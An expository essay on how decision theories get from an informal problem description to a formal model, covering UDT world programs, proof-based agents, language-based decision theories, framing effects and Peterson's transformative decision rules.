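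*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which the forum writer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, can take an input of this kind, called a *world program*. A world program computes everything that happens, including what the agent does, and returns the resulting utility. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it could be as short as this:

```
def world():
    if agent() == "one box":
        opaque = 1000000
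    else:
        opaque = 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

Here `agent()` runs the code of the agent's decision procedure, which we would have to write separately. In the first call, the predictor runs a copy of the procedure to decide whether to fill the opaque box. In the second, the agent chooses. We know this from the story, since the program doesn't label either call as a prediction or a choice. The program returns 1,000,000 if the agent always takes one box and 1,000 if it always takes both.

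The theory must first establish which parts of the program are the agent. If both calls to `agent()` count, we change them together. Then "one box" gives 1,000,000 and "both boxes" gives 1,000, so one-boxing is better. If only the second call counts, because the first belongs to the predictor, we hold the first fixed and change only the second. Then taking both boxes gives exactly 1,000 more, whatever the first call returns, so two-boxing is better. The program is precise, but it doesn't settle which calls count, and the verdict depends on that choice.

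The two calls here have the same name, but a predictor could instead run a translation of the agent's code into another programming language, or a deliberately scrambled version. Soares and Fallenstein ask how UDT is supposed to recognize the same algorithm in either form. Even finding every copy would not be enough, because an opponent's action can depend on the agent's without the opponent being a copy. They imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

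The second task is to work out what would follow from each output. Any particular `agent()` in this example has only one output, so we face the same difficulty as in Demski and Garrabrant's example with the two bills.

Soares and Fallenstein's main attempt at both tasks is the algorithm mentioned earlier, which needs lists of policies and outcomes as well as source code. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checking each policy in turn. For each pair, it looks for a proof that if the agent's code outputs this policy, the world's code outputs this outcome. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. The algorithm returns the first policy for which such a proof exists. If it finds none, it returns the first policy in alphabetical order.

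For the program above, the best conceivable outcome is 1,001,000. The agent could get it only if the two calls to the same code returned different answers, so ordinarily there is no proof that either policy achieves it. The next best outcome is 1,000,000. One can prove that one-boxing achieves it by substituting "one box" for both calls and computing the result, so the algorithm returns "one box". Nobody had to mark the agent in advance, because the proof uses the fact that both calls run the same code. If the predictor ran a translation of that code instead, the proof would also have to show that the translation always agrees with the original.

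The algorithm can go badly wrong when the agent is too simple. Suppose the agent is a single line of code that always returns "one box". Peano arithmetic proves that this agent doesn't output "both boxes". A statement "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so Peano arithmetic also proves that if this agent outputs "both boxes", the world outputs 1,001,000. The algorithm finds that proof while checking the best outcome, and it returns "both boxes". For an agent that always takes both boxes, the algorithm returns "one box" by the same reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein describe this failure with an agent that always outputs "Low", and wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

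The failure does not occur in the important case where the agent's own code is the proof-searching algorithm. If the algorithm picked a policy because of a proof that the agent would not pick it, that choice would contradict the proof, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. But checking whether a proof exists still requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can answer in general. The algorithm also needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome, so it has trouble with chance and cannot handle the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

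Changing the format could avoid most of this. In a forum debate about world programs, one writer preferred to have the theory read the program and output a strategy, which the program would then take as input. For Newcomb's problem, the program would contain `strategy` in place of `agent()`, so anyone could try "one box" and "both boxes" and compare the results. Another participant objected that the world contains the agent, so a world program should have no inputs and should include the decision theory as a subroutine. The first writer thought this lost the distinction between a question and its answer. It would also allow silly problems, such as one that pays a dollar if and only if the source code of the decision theory is a prime number.

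A third response in that debate is that UDT is an attempt to discover how the outcome depends on the agent's decision, so using a program that takes the strategy as input means assuming that someone has already discovered this. I think this is the only response that addresses the central issue.

The programmer makes that discovery when deciding where to write `strategy`. Putting it in both places gives one-boxing, and putting it only in the second gives two-boxing.

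Another forum writer divided UDT along the same line. "Simple" UDT starts from a set of possible histories with every point where the agent chooses already marked. The writer considered it a complete solution to the problems it applies to and saw little need for further research on it. "General" UDT starts from something like a large program that computes a universe, or the initial state of a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. It has to find the agent by itself, and the writer said it had many unsolved problems. Some cellular automata can also run backwards, so their rules don't supply a direction of cause and effect.

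### Common sense as part of the input

World programs leave out the first step of model construction, from the story to a precise world. The defender of EDT also argued that decision theorists of every school rely on common sense for that step. For example, records of how some patients responded to a drug are relevant to another patient only if the drug works through human biology, which is much the same in both, and not through the positions of the stars. This assumption isn't in the records, but a supporter of CDT needs it to draw a graph and a supporter of EDT needs it to assign probabilities. If relying on unwritten common sense violates Shpitser's first condition, everyone in the dispute violates it, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one theory to another.

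The defender responded by treating common sense as information the agent already has. Using it is a shortcut, roughly equivalent to a longer calculation with a prior that contains the same assumptions. We can write this by giving model construction a second input, *k*, for background knowledge, so that the complete procedure returns *r*(*m*(*d*, *k*)). In Newcomb's problem, *k* would include facts that the storyteller leaves out because every reader knows them, such as that money doesn't vanish from closed boxes and that people generally prefer more of it.

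This is a reasonable reply as long as *k* contains only what supporters of rival theories can all accept. They agree about closed boxes and money, but not about whether the opaque box would have been empty if a woman who took only that box had taken both. Supporters of FDT usually say that it would, and supporters of CDT that it would still have been full. If *k* includes either answer, calling it common sense hides the fact that *k* already contains the disputed part of the theory.

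The reply also leaves open who, if anyone, has to write *k* down. Shpitser asked for steps that *he* could follow, and he could use his own common sense to carry out the instruction "draw an arrow wherever one thing directly influences another". On that reading, a method could meet his first condition without anyone writing out *k*. But he also said that the aim was to build agents that act well, and a machine can follow the instruction only if it can tell what influences what. Either its designers have to supply *k* or the machine has to learn it, as the defender imagined AIXI doing.

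## Theories whose options are sentences or programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) build part of the problem description into the theory. Savage's framework starts with states and outcomes and defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. But in real life, people choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank" without being given a list of states. Blume and colleagues take such phrases as the options and derive the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences.

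### Programs as options

Their language has two kinds of basic expression. A *primitive test* is a yes-or-no question about the world, such as whether the economy will be strong next year, and "not" and "and" combine primitive tests into longer ones. A *primitive choice* is a simple option, such as buying 100 shares of IBM. If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are choices, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a choice, and it can appear inside a longer one. Blume and colleagues treat all these choices as programs: strings of symbols that get a meaning only later. (A second version of the language also lets the agent randomize between programs.)

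Suppose the only test is whether the broker recommends IBM, and the only primitive choices are buying IBM and buying Google. Every program then amounts to one of these four:

| Program | Broker recommends IBM | Broker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always IBM | IBM | IBM |
| Follow the broker | IBM | Google |
| Defy the broker | Google | IBM |
| Always Google | Google | Google |

The column headings are *atoms*. An atom is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests, so *n* tests give 2ⁿ atoms.

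The main axiom, *cancellation*, compares two lists of programs, *a*₁, …, *aₙ* and *b*₁, …, *bₙ*. Suppose that at every atom the two lists produce the same primitive choices, each the same number of times. Then:

if *aᵢ* is at least as good as *bᵢ* for every *i* < *n*, then *bₙ* is at least as good as *aₙ*.

For example, let the first list be "defy" and "follow", and the second "always Google" and "always IBM". At either atom, each list produces IBM once and Google once. So if defying the broker is at least as good as always buying Google, then always buying IBM must be at least as good as following the broker. This is sensible, because the programs in each comparison differ only when the broker doesn't recommend IBM, and then the first buys IBM and the second buys Google. An agent who has compared one pair can use the axiom to compare the other, without anyone specifying a probability or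 a utility.

Blume and colleagues prove a *representation theorem*, which links such axioms to expected utility. If the agent can compare any two programs, her preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability distribution, a utility function and a way of reading programs as functions from states to outcomes, such that she prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. If she can't compare some programs, a stronger form of cancellation yields a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. One program is then at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair.

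### How a model comes out of the preferences

Suppose the agent ranks the four programs in the order of the table, with "always IBM" at the top. She prefers following the broker to defying him, so the proof needs a model in which following ranks above defying.

It first uses the atoms as provisional states and the primitive choices as provisional outcomes. It then looks for a number for each combination of atom and choice, so that the programs' totals match her ranking. For instance, Google could get 0 at every atom, and IBM could get 2 if the broker recommends it and 1 if he doesn't. The totals from the top of her ranking to the bottom are then 3, 2, 1 and 0, with 2 for following the broker and 1 for defying him. If no suitable numbers existed, there would be some collection of her preferences in which the programs she preferred, taken together, produced exactly the same choices at every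 atom as the programs she rejected, although at least one of the preferences was strict. Cancellation rules this out.

These numbers still combine how likely the agent thinks an atom is with how much she values the result. The proof separates the two by assigning the atoms any nonzero probabilities and dividing each number by its atom's probability. If a recommendation has a probability of 0.5, IBM has a utility of 4 with a recommendation and 2 without one. The expected utility of following is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the expected utility of defying is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a recommendation has a probability of only 0.1, IBM has a utility of 20 with one and about 1.1 without, and the expected utilities are again 2 and 1. So her preferences are consistent with her giving a recommendation either probability.

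This freedom arises because the proof treats "IBM after a recommendation" and "IBM without one" as different outcomes. If IBM must have the same utility in both cases, only probabilities above 0.5 fit her ranking. Blume and colleagues accept that describing the agent in terms of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

The theorem starts with the agent's ranking of the programs and derives a model that would explain it, so it doesn't supply the missing function *m*, which would turn a description into a model before the agent chooses. Someone who doesn't know whether to follow her broker can't find out by constructing a model this way, since the construction requires her answer. It can help her only when her answer follows by cancellation from preferences she already has.

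### Acts described by their results

Blume and colleagues leave the primitive choices unanalysed, so nothing in the theory connects the phrase "buy IBM" with owning IBM shares. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2021) gives the primitive choices some content. Its basic acts have the form do(*φ*), which means making the sentence *φ* true. One example is raising the minimum wage to $15. Everyone agrees that the wage will be $15 afterwards, but the sentence is *underspecified*, because it is true in many different states, including some where businesses close and some where none do.

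To fill the gap, Bjorndahl and Halpern borrow a device that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used to interpret counterfactual sentences ("if *φ* were true, …"). A *selection function* *c* takes the current state *ω* and the sentence *φ*, and returns the closest state to *ω* in which *φ* is true. The agent evaluates do(*φ*) as if it led to that state, so its expected utility is

Σ *P*(*ω*) × *U*(*c*(*ω*, *φ*)),

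where the sum runs over the possible current states. Outcomes in this theory are simply states.

Suppose a policymaker thinks the economy is healthy with probability 0.6 and weak with probability 0.4. If it is healthy, the closest state with a $15 wage has no closures and a utility of 10. If it is weak, the closest such state has many closures and a utility of −20. Leaving the wage alone has a utility of 0. Raising the wage has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so leaving it alone is better. The program "if the economy is healthy then raise the wage" is better still, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A colleague with the same probabilities and utilities might expect no closures even in a weak economy, and so value the unconditional rise at 10. The two would disagree only about which states are closest.

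Closeness also comes from the agent's preferences. Let *X* and *Y* be complete descriptions of how things might turn out. If the agent, given the current state, is indifferent between making "*X* or *Y*" true and making *X* true, then *X* counts as at least as close as *Y*. Bjorndahl and Halpern add three axioms to cancellation:

- Making a sentence true only in cases where it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
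- Suppose *φ* is equivalent to a list of alternatives joined by "or". Given a complete description of the current state, doing *φ* must be as good as doing some particular alternative on the list.
- Closeness is transitive: if *X* is at least as close as *Y*, and *Y* as *Z*, then *X* is at least as close as *Z*.

An agent who satisfies all four behaves as if she first made each underspecified act definite and then maximized expected utility.

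The second of these axioms excludes some reasonable people. Suppose another policymaker thinks that raising the wage in a weak economy has an even chance of causing closures. With the utilities above, she values the act at −5. But the specific alternatives are worth 10 and −20, so she isn't indifferent between the act and either of them. For her to satisfy the axiom, and for the theorem to apply, someone must first add a sentence to the language whose truth settles whether businesses would close.

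The axioms also leave open which counterfactual is correct in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is infallible and, in the current state, the woman takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. The closest state in which she takes only the opaque box depends on what closeness preserves. If it preserves the contents, the box is still empty and she gets nothing. If it preserves the predictor's accuracy, the box is full and she gets $1,000,000. An agent can satisfy all four axioms on either view, so the theory can represent both one-boxers and two-boxers, but it treats the disputed counterfactual as a feature of the agent's preferences.

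### Longer plans, causal models and worst cases

*Sequential Language-based Decisions*, by Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), extends the theory to plans with several steps. In one example, an agent decides whether to walk to a café and then phone a friend if the café is open, or to phone first. Because each act is interpreted as a function from states to states, the theory can interpret "do *α*, then *β*" by applying *α*'s function and then *β*'s. But an atom describing the present may not determine the results of later tests, since a café that is open now may be closed when she arrives. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore rewrite each plan in a standard form that specifies, for each atom, a first step and the rest of the plan. The rest has the same form, so it can respond to the new state. They assume that the agent can compare any two plans consistently, and the only other axiom they need is cancellation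 for the rewritten plans.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont 2024) derives a causal model from an agent's preferences among acts, which are interventions on variables, combined by "if … then … else". Suppose that in a given situation the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is indifferent between raising interest rates and raising them while also setting unemployment to 6%. Halpern and Piermont interpret this as a judgement that raising rates would itself bring unemployment to 6%. But the Federal Reserve might be indifferent because it doesn't care about unemployment, and then its preferences don't identify a unique causal model. The axioms also require the agent to be certain of the causal equations, so it can be uncertain only about circumstances outside the model.

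This recovers the graph implicit in an agent's existing preferences between interventions. As a source of the graph that CDT takes as input, it faces the same obstacle as the broker example, because an agent that needs a graph to form those preferences has to get it somewhere else.

The closest state isn't the only way to complete an underspecified description. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, study an agent who judges each description by its worst case. They have in mind someone negotiating a contract, who expects the other side to exploit every gap in the wording. Their agent ranks descriptions directly, and two main axioms characterize her:

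- A more specific description is at least as good as a less specific one, because adding detail can only remove bad possibilities.
- If *a* and *a*′ are each strictly better than *b*, then "*a* or *a*′" is strictly better than *b* too.

From these preferences, Piermont and Pivato construct a set of outcomes and a ranking of them. A description can fit more than one outcome, just as "apple" fits more than one apple. If closures are possible, their agent values "raise the wage" at −20, even in a healthy economy, and "raise the wage without closures" at 10. The first policymaker values both at 10 in a healthy economy, because she already expects no closures there. For her, adding detail can make a description worse, since "raise the wage and cause closures" is worth −20. Piermont and Pivato also mention the opposite case, in which the agent or an ally will settle the details left out of a description,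 and the agent judges each description by its best outcome. The appropriate rule seems to depend on who or what settles those details, which the sentence may not specify.

### The same facts in different words

Framing effects are a good test of whether putting language into the input achieves anything. A *framing effect* occurs when people choose differently because someone has worded the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which was expected to kill 600 people. The respondents chose between two programmes:

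- Under Programme A, "200 people will be saved".
- Under Programme B, there is a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will be.

Of these respondents, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read the same story with different options:

- Under Programme C, "400 people will die".
- Under Programme D, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that 600 people will.

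Only 22% chose C, although it seems to be A reworded. If the two groups were comparable, at least half of the respondents would have switched between the certain programme and the gamble had they read the other version. Nobody in this comparison answered both versions, so we can't tell which ones would have switched.

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) had already offered an explanation for such results by dividing a decision into two phases. In the *editing phase*, the person simplifies the options. She codes results as gains or losses from some reference point, combines identical results, separates out anything certain, drops what the options share, rounds numbers, and discards options that are clearly worse. In the *evaluation phase*, she assigns values to the edited options and picks the best. Editing resembles *m* and evaluation resembles *r*, so this is a complete procedure,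 though Kahneman and Tversky intended it to describe how people choose, not how they should.

In the disease problem, "saved" leads people to code the results as gains, and "die" leads them to code the results as losses. Suppose, for simplicity, that value grows with the square root of the number of people and that probabilities are used without adjustment. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain programme is better. Losing 400 for certain is worth −√400 = −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble is better. The evaluation rule is the same in both cases, so the switch comes entirely from the editing.

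However, the editing phase mostly begins with options that already consist of amounts and probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky limited their 1979 discussion to problems that need no further editing or whose edited form is clear. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) says that prospect theory, when applied to sums of money, still bases preferences on outcomes and so cannot explain several experimental regularities.

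A theory over programs can represent the switch without a reference point. Let *s* be a test for the "saved" description of the disease problem, and *d* a test for the "die" description. The agent prefers the certain programme if *s* and the gamble if *d*. With two tests there are four atoms, and the proof's method needs a number for how much better the certain programme is at each one. These will do:

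| Atom | Advantage of the certain programme |
|---|---|
| *s* and *d* | 0 |
| *s* but not *d* | 1 |
| *d* but not *s* | −1 |
| neither | 0 |

Given *s*, the first two rows are relevant and the total is 1, so she picks the certain programme. Given *d*, the first and third rows are relevant and the total is −1, so she picks the gamble. Her preferences satisfy cancellation, so she counts as an expected utility maximizer. This is possible because her state space includes the two middle rows, which an experimenter would regard as impossible.

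Blume and colleagues let the modeller exclude such rows with a *theory*, a set of tests that the agent takes to be true whatever happens. If her theory includes "*s* if and only if *d*", the middle rows disappear. The number in the first row would then have to be both positive and negative, so no representation exists. They apply this analysis to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on lung cancer treatment, in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when the figures were given as survival rates, and 44% did when the same figures were given as death rates.

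Sentences can also be equivalent because of their logical form. Few people would notice that "(*t*₁ and *t*₂) or *t*₃" is equivalent to "not ((not *t*₁ and not *t*₃) or (not *t*₂ and not *t*₃))". To model agents who miss such equivalences, Blume and colleagues allow states in which a test and its negation are both true, or neither is. They show that their theorems still hold with small changes.

Bjorndahl and Halpern's theories are less permissive. In one, the axiom about alternatives makes an agent indifferent between do(*φ*) and do(*φ*′) whenever *φ* and *φ*′ are logically equivalent, because *φ*′ can be the only alternative on the list. Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that people might react differently to requiring that every citizen be paid at least $15 an hour and requiring every business owner to pay at least that much. This theory can still represent that difference if each wording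 gets its own basic sentence. In their theory of longer plans, cancellation also makes an agent indifferent between logically equivalent options, as they acknowledge.

### Describing the agent or criticizing her

Blume and colleagues write that they are "not taking a stand" on the normative implications, so they leave open whether the agent who switches is making a mistake. Under their theorem, she is consistent relative to a theory that omits the equivalence of the two descriptions but inconsistent relative to one that includes it. They suggest that a modeller who considers the descriptions equivalent could measure her framing bias by the probability she gives to states where one description is true and the other false. But her choices alone may not determine that probability, since the proof can divide by any positive probabilities, as in the broker example.

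Even so, the framework allows some criticism of the agent. Suppose someone explains to her that if 200 of 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, and she agrees that the two descriptions are equivalent. Her own theory now includes "*s* if and only if *d*". If she still prefers the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, she violates cancellation by her own standards. Before the explanation, the fault was in how she understood the options, which is part of *m*. Afterwards, no single expected-utility model can represent her preferences.

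A decision rule on its own gives less basis for criticism. If an agent builds a separate model for each wording of a problem, *r* returns the best act for each model, and her choices can differ without violating *r*. A critic has to add the requirement that if *d*₁ and *d*₂ describe the same situation, then *m*(*d*₁) and *m*(*d*₂) should agree in everything that affects the choice. Anyone who thinks that framing effects are irrational, and that decision theory should explain why, therefore has a reason to include *m* in the theory.

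The requirement needs a standard for when two descriptions are equivalent, and the descriptions in the disease problem may not be. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If they also judge each sentence by its worst case, as Piermont and Pivato's agent would, they will treat Programme A as saving 200 people and Programme C as saving nobody. A and C would then be different options, so it would be reasonable to prefer A to its gamble and D to C.

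Such a defence is harder to make for the results of an insurance study by Johnson and colleagues (1993), which Blume and colleagues also cite. Participants offered to pay more for a policy covering hospitalization for any disease or accident than for one covering hospitalization for any reason, even though the second policy covers everything the first does.

### What still needs translating

Someone still has to translate the problem from English into the formal language. Blume and colleagues do this by hand for the cancer experiment. For each of three dates and each number from 0 to 100, they introduce one test for that many patients being alive and another for that many having died. This lets them represent an agent who doesn't connect the survival figures with the mortality figures. If they had translated "90 live" and "10 die" as the same test, they couldn't have represented the framing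 effect. The translation therefore determines in advance which differences in wording the theory can represent.

It also makes the model enormous. Including the two tests for the treatments, there are 608 primitive tests and more than 10¹⁸⁰ atoms before any theory excludes some. Blume and colleagues require the agent to have preferences only over the programs under consideration, so she needn't think about most of these atoms. Bjorndahl and Halpern's one-step theory requires more, because the available acts must include making true each atom and each pair of atoms joined by "or". Ten basic sentences already give 1,024 atoms and 523,776 pairs. Bjorndahl and Halpern leave open whether a weaker assumption would do.

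Blume and colleagues claim that their approach makes decision theory easier to test. An experimenter who gives people a word problem usually tests the theory together with her own model of the problem, as philosophers do with their stories. If the options are programs, she can check the axioms without assigning states and outcomes. This is an advantage, but the participants in the cancer experiment read English, so the experimenter's conclusions still depend on how she translated the problem.

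If the agent already has suitable preferences, these theories therefore derive a model's states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from formal sentences. They don't divide the original description into tests and choices, list the available options, or determine what an undecided agent should prefer. The least translation is left when the options really are texts, as when a client chooses between two standing orders to her broker. Even then, somebody has to decide whether "if the broker is enthusiastic" and "if the broker recommends it" are the same test.

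## Rules for building the model

One option is to make this translation an official part of decision theory while admitting that it isn't mathematics. A commenter in a forum discussion of timeless decision theory described a decision theory as having two parts. A "blah blah verbal algorithm" turns descriptions of real problems into a certain kind of formal structure, and a mathematical algorithm takes that structure and outputs a decision. In the earlier notation, the theory is the pair (*m*, *r*), where *m* may consist of instructions in ordinary language.

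*m* must return something that *r* can accept. The commenter couldn't assess the theory under discussion because the structure between the two parts was unclear. It seemed to be a causal graph with extra "logical" arrows, which start from nodes that stand for logical facts, such as the output of a particular function. The commenter asked why such a graph would never contain a loop. Another participant answered that arrows can run from logical nodes to physical ones but not back, which would rule out any loop containing both kinds of node. This answer amounts to a rule for building models that applies to every story.

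### Splitting the dry weather

Without such rules, a modeller can change the advice through choices that look harmless. Suppose a host assigns a utility of 10 to an outdoor party in dry weather, 0 to an outdoor party in wet weather, and 6 to an indoor party in any weather. She has no idea how likely rain is, so she uses the *principle of insufficient reason*, which gives every state the same probability.

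If her states are "rain" and "dry", the outdoor party has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should stay indoors. If her states are "rain", "overcast" and "sunny", it has an expected utility of ⅔ × 10 ≈ 6.67, so she should go outdoors. In both lists, the states exclude one another and cover every possibility. The outdoor party is better whenever the probability of dry weather is above 0.6, and the host raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.67 by splitting dry weather into two states. If she distinguished 99 kinds of dry weather, the outdoor party would have an expected utility of 9.9.

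*Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) states a condition called *State-Individuation Invariance*: whether one option is at least as good as another shouldn't depend on whether someone splits a state into two duplicates. Ranking options by expected utility, with every state equally probable, violates this condition. In the paper's example, one option has utilities of 8 and 2 in two states, and another has utilities of 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option is worth 5 and the second 4. But if we split the second state into two duplicates and give all three states equal probabilities, the first is worth (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and the second (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, so the ranking reverses.

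### Rules that turn one model into another

The philosopher Martin Peterson has developed a general theory of such steps. He represents a decision problem by four sets: the acts, the states, the probability functions that the agent allows, and the utility functions that she allows. The last two sets can be empty at first, so the host's problem counts as a formal decision problem even before she has any probabilities. Peterson distinguishes between two kinds of rule:

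- An *effective* decision rule takes a formal decision problem and selects one or more acts.
- A *transformative* decision rule takes a formal decision problem and returns another one.

An effective rule is what we have been calling *r*. A transformative rule has the form

*t* : models → models,

so a modeller could build *m* by writing down a first model and then applying several transformative rules to it. Peterson's *Transformative Decision Rules* (2003) gives the principle of insufficient reason as an example, since it adds equal probabilities to a problem that had none. Other examples are:

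- *Merger of states*: if two states have the same outcomes under every act, combine them into one, and add their probabilities if these are known.
- *The de minimis rule*: ignore possibilities whose probability is below some very low threshold.
- *E-admissibility*, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi: keep only the acts that maximize expected utility under at least one of the allowed pairs of probability and utility functions.

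Each of these rules may seem reasonable, but the result can depend on the order in which we apply them. Peterson, in *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, imagines a photographer who has heard that Julia Roberts will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. He can stay in America or fly to Paris, and he knows nothing about the probabilities. His payoffs are:

| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
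|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fly to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the photographer first assigns equal probabilities and then merges the two American cities, Paris has a probability of 1/3. Staying is worth about $6,667 and flying about $5,667, so he stays. If he merges the cities first, there are only two states, and Paris gets a probability of 1/2. Staying is then worth $5,000 and flying $5,500, so he flies. Peterson thinks it would beg the question to insist that one of these models is better than the other. If they are equally reasonable, they are what Peterson calls *rival formalizations* of the problem. Peterson's thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules: Foundations and Applications*, argues that in general no single representation of a decision problem is strictly better than all the alternatives.

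In *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, the forum writer lukeprog asked for a solution. Several readers replied that Peterson was using a trick, because he had already given Paris a probability of 1/3 and was not entitled to change it. But a photographer who merges the cities first has never given Paris that probability. Their reply shows that the photographer can't use both models at once, and Peterson would agree.

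Another reader argued that the photographer has to merge states before applying the principle of insufficient reason, because merger only allows us to add *known* probabilities and the principle merely stipulates them. Merging first would also settle the host's problem. Each of her acts has the same outcome in overcast weather as in sunny weather, so she would merge the two, give dry weather a probability of 1/2, and hold the party indoors.

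However, whether two states have the same outcomes depends on which acts are on the list. Suppose the host could also spend the day selling sun hats, which has a utility of 1 if it is sunny and 0 otherwise. Overcast and sunny weather now differ under one of her acts, so she can't merge them. With three equally probable states, the expected utilities are 6.67 for the outdoor party, 6 for the indoor party and 0.33 for selling hats. Adding the option to sell hats, which she would never choose, therefore makes her move the party outdoors.

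Another suggestion in the thread was to stop looking for a rule and ask how likely Paris would have to be for the answer to change. With these payoffs, the photographer should stay if the probability of Paris is below 4/9. He may know enough about film stars to judge whether it is, since he presumably knows where Roberts lives and what language she speaks. This is good practical advice, but it requires dropping the assumption that he knows nothing about the probabilities.

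Some participants hoped to get the probabilities from *Solomonoff induction*, which assigns higher prior probabilities to sequences of symbols that short computer programs can produce. One participant pointed out that Roberts being in New York is not a sequence of symbols, although the sentence "Julia Roberts is in New York" is one. The sentence's probability would vary with its language and spelling. A defender replied that Solomonoff induction applies to an agent's sensory data and that later evidence would matter far more than the prior in a case like this. The photographer still needs a way to get from sensory data to the three columns in his table.

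### When the order makes no difference

Peterson argues that a reasonable set of transformative rules should give the same result in whatever order we apply them. For two rules *t* and *u* and a model *M*, this requires

*t*(*u*(*M*)) = *u*(*t*(*M*)).

In *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules* (2005), Peterson and Hansson prove that a single axiom characterizes the sets of rules for which the order of application doesn't matter. Their result also fixes a problem that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld found in an earlier axiomatization by Peterson.

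The photographer's two rules fail this requirement, and merger and the de minimis rule can fail it too. Suppose an engineer ignores any state with a probability below one in a million. A disaster could result from either of two faults, each with a probability of 0.6 in a million, and the outcomes are the same whichever fault occurs. If she applies the de minimis rule first, she deletes both states, and her model omits the disaster. If she merges them first, the combined state has a probability of 1.2 in a million, so she keeps it.

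Order-independence therefore rules out some bad combinations of rules, but it isn't enough. If we use only the principle of insufficient reason, order can't matter, yet the host still gets different advice from her two lists of weather. Order-independence compares the results of applying rules in different orders to the *same* starting model, and the host's trouble comes from having two starting models.

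Peterson also uses transformative rules to break up the principle of maximizing expected utility. We can do something similar for the outdoor party, with a probability of 2/3 for dry weather:

1. Split dry weather into two states, so that all three states have a probability of 1/3. The outdoor party has utilities of 10, 10 and 0, and the indoor party has 6 in each.
2. Treat a gain in one state as cancelling an equal loss in another state that is equally probable. The outdoor party is then as good as one with a utility of 6.67 in every state.
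3. Merge the three states, since they now have the same outcomes under each act.
4. Choose the act with the larger number.

Only the last step selects an act. *An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility* defends the principle by decomposing it into reasonable subrules, without assuming the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two gambles shouldn't depend on what they have in common. The decomposition also shows that we can draw the line between building a model and applying a rule in different places. If we count the first three steps as model construction, *r* is "choose the larger number".

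Other rules allow the same kind of division. *Great Expectations. Part II* defines a *decision rule transformation* *τ*, which turns the inputs of one rule into inputs of another. An agent who applies the second rule to the transformed model behaves like someone who applies the first rule to the original. For example, under *minimax regret*, the host calculates how much worse each act is than the best act available in each state, then chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 6 for the outdoor party (if it rains) and 4 for the indoor party (if it is dry), so she stays indoors. We could instead replace her utilities with the negatives of these shortfalls and choose the act with the best worst case. The worst cases are then −6 and −4, so she still stays indoors.

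All of these transformations start from a formal problem, which by Peterson's definition includes at least one act and one state. So none of his rules turns the rumour about Julia Roberts into a table with two acts and three cities.

Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, give a rule that applies slightly earlier, while someone is still choosing the states. They say that a problem isn't properly defined if the decision-maker can partly control which state occurs. For example, "fire" and "no fire" are bad states for a homeowner who can take precautions. She should instead use *reaction functions*, such as "a fire only if she takes no precautions", which are like the redrawn states of the student with the exam. With two possible results, two acts give four reaction functions and ten acts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

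The homeowner must know her possible acts and results before she can list the reaction functions. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a problem's description often doesn't include them, and that thinking of possible acts is a large part of the work in business strategy. She must also know what counts as control, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

### Small worlds and the grand world

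The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that tables of acts and states have been the standard way to characterize decision problems since Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage knew that every such table leaves most things out. He thought it would be absurd to take the advice to look before you leap to its limit, which would require a person to choose one plan for her whole life after considering every possible state of the world in full detail. In practice, people isolate a small world from the *grand world*, which contains everything that could matter.

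A state of the small world is a set of states of the grand world. "Rain", for example, covers every grand-world state in which it rains. Outcomes are harder to simplify. The host gives "an outdoor party in dry weather" a single utility, but how good the party is depends on which guests come and whether they get on. In the grand world, her outcome is itself an act with uncertain results.

Savage wanted a small world to be a *real microcosm*, his term for one that meets two conditions. First, the agent's preferences within it must satisfy his axioms, so that we can derive probabilities and utilities from them. Second, the derived probabilities must agree with her probabilities in the grand world.

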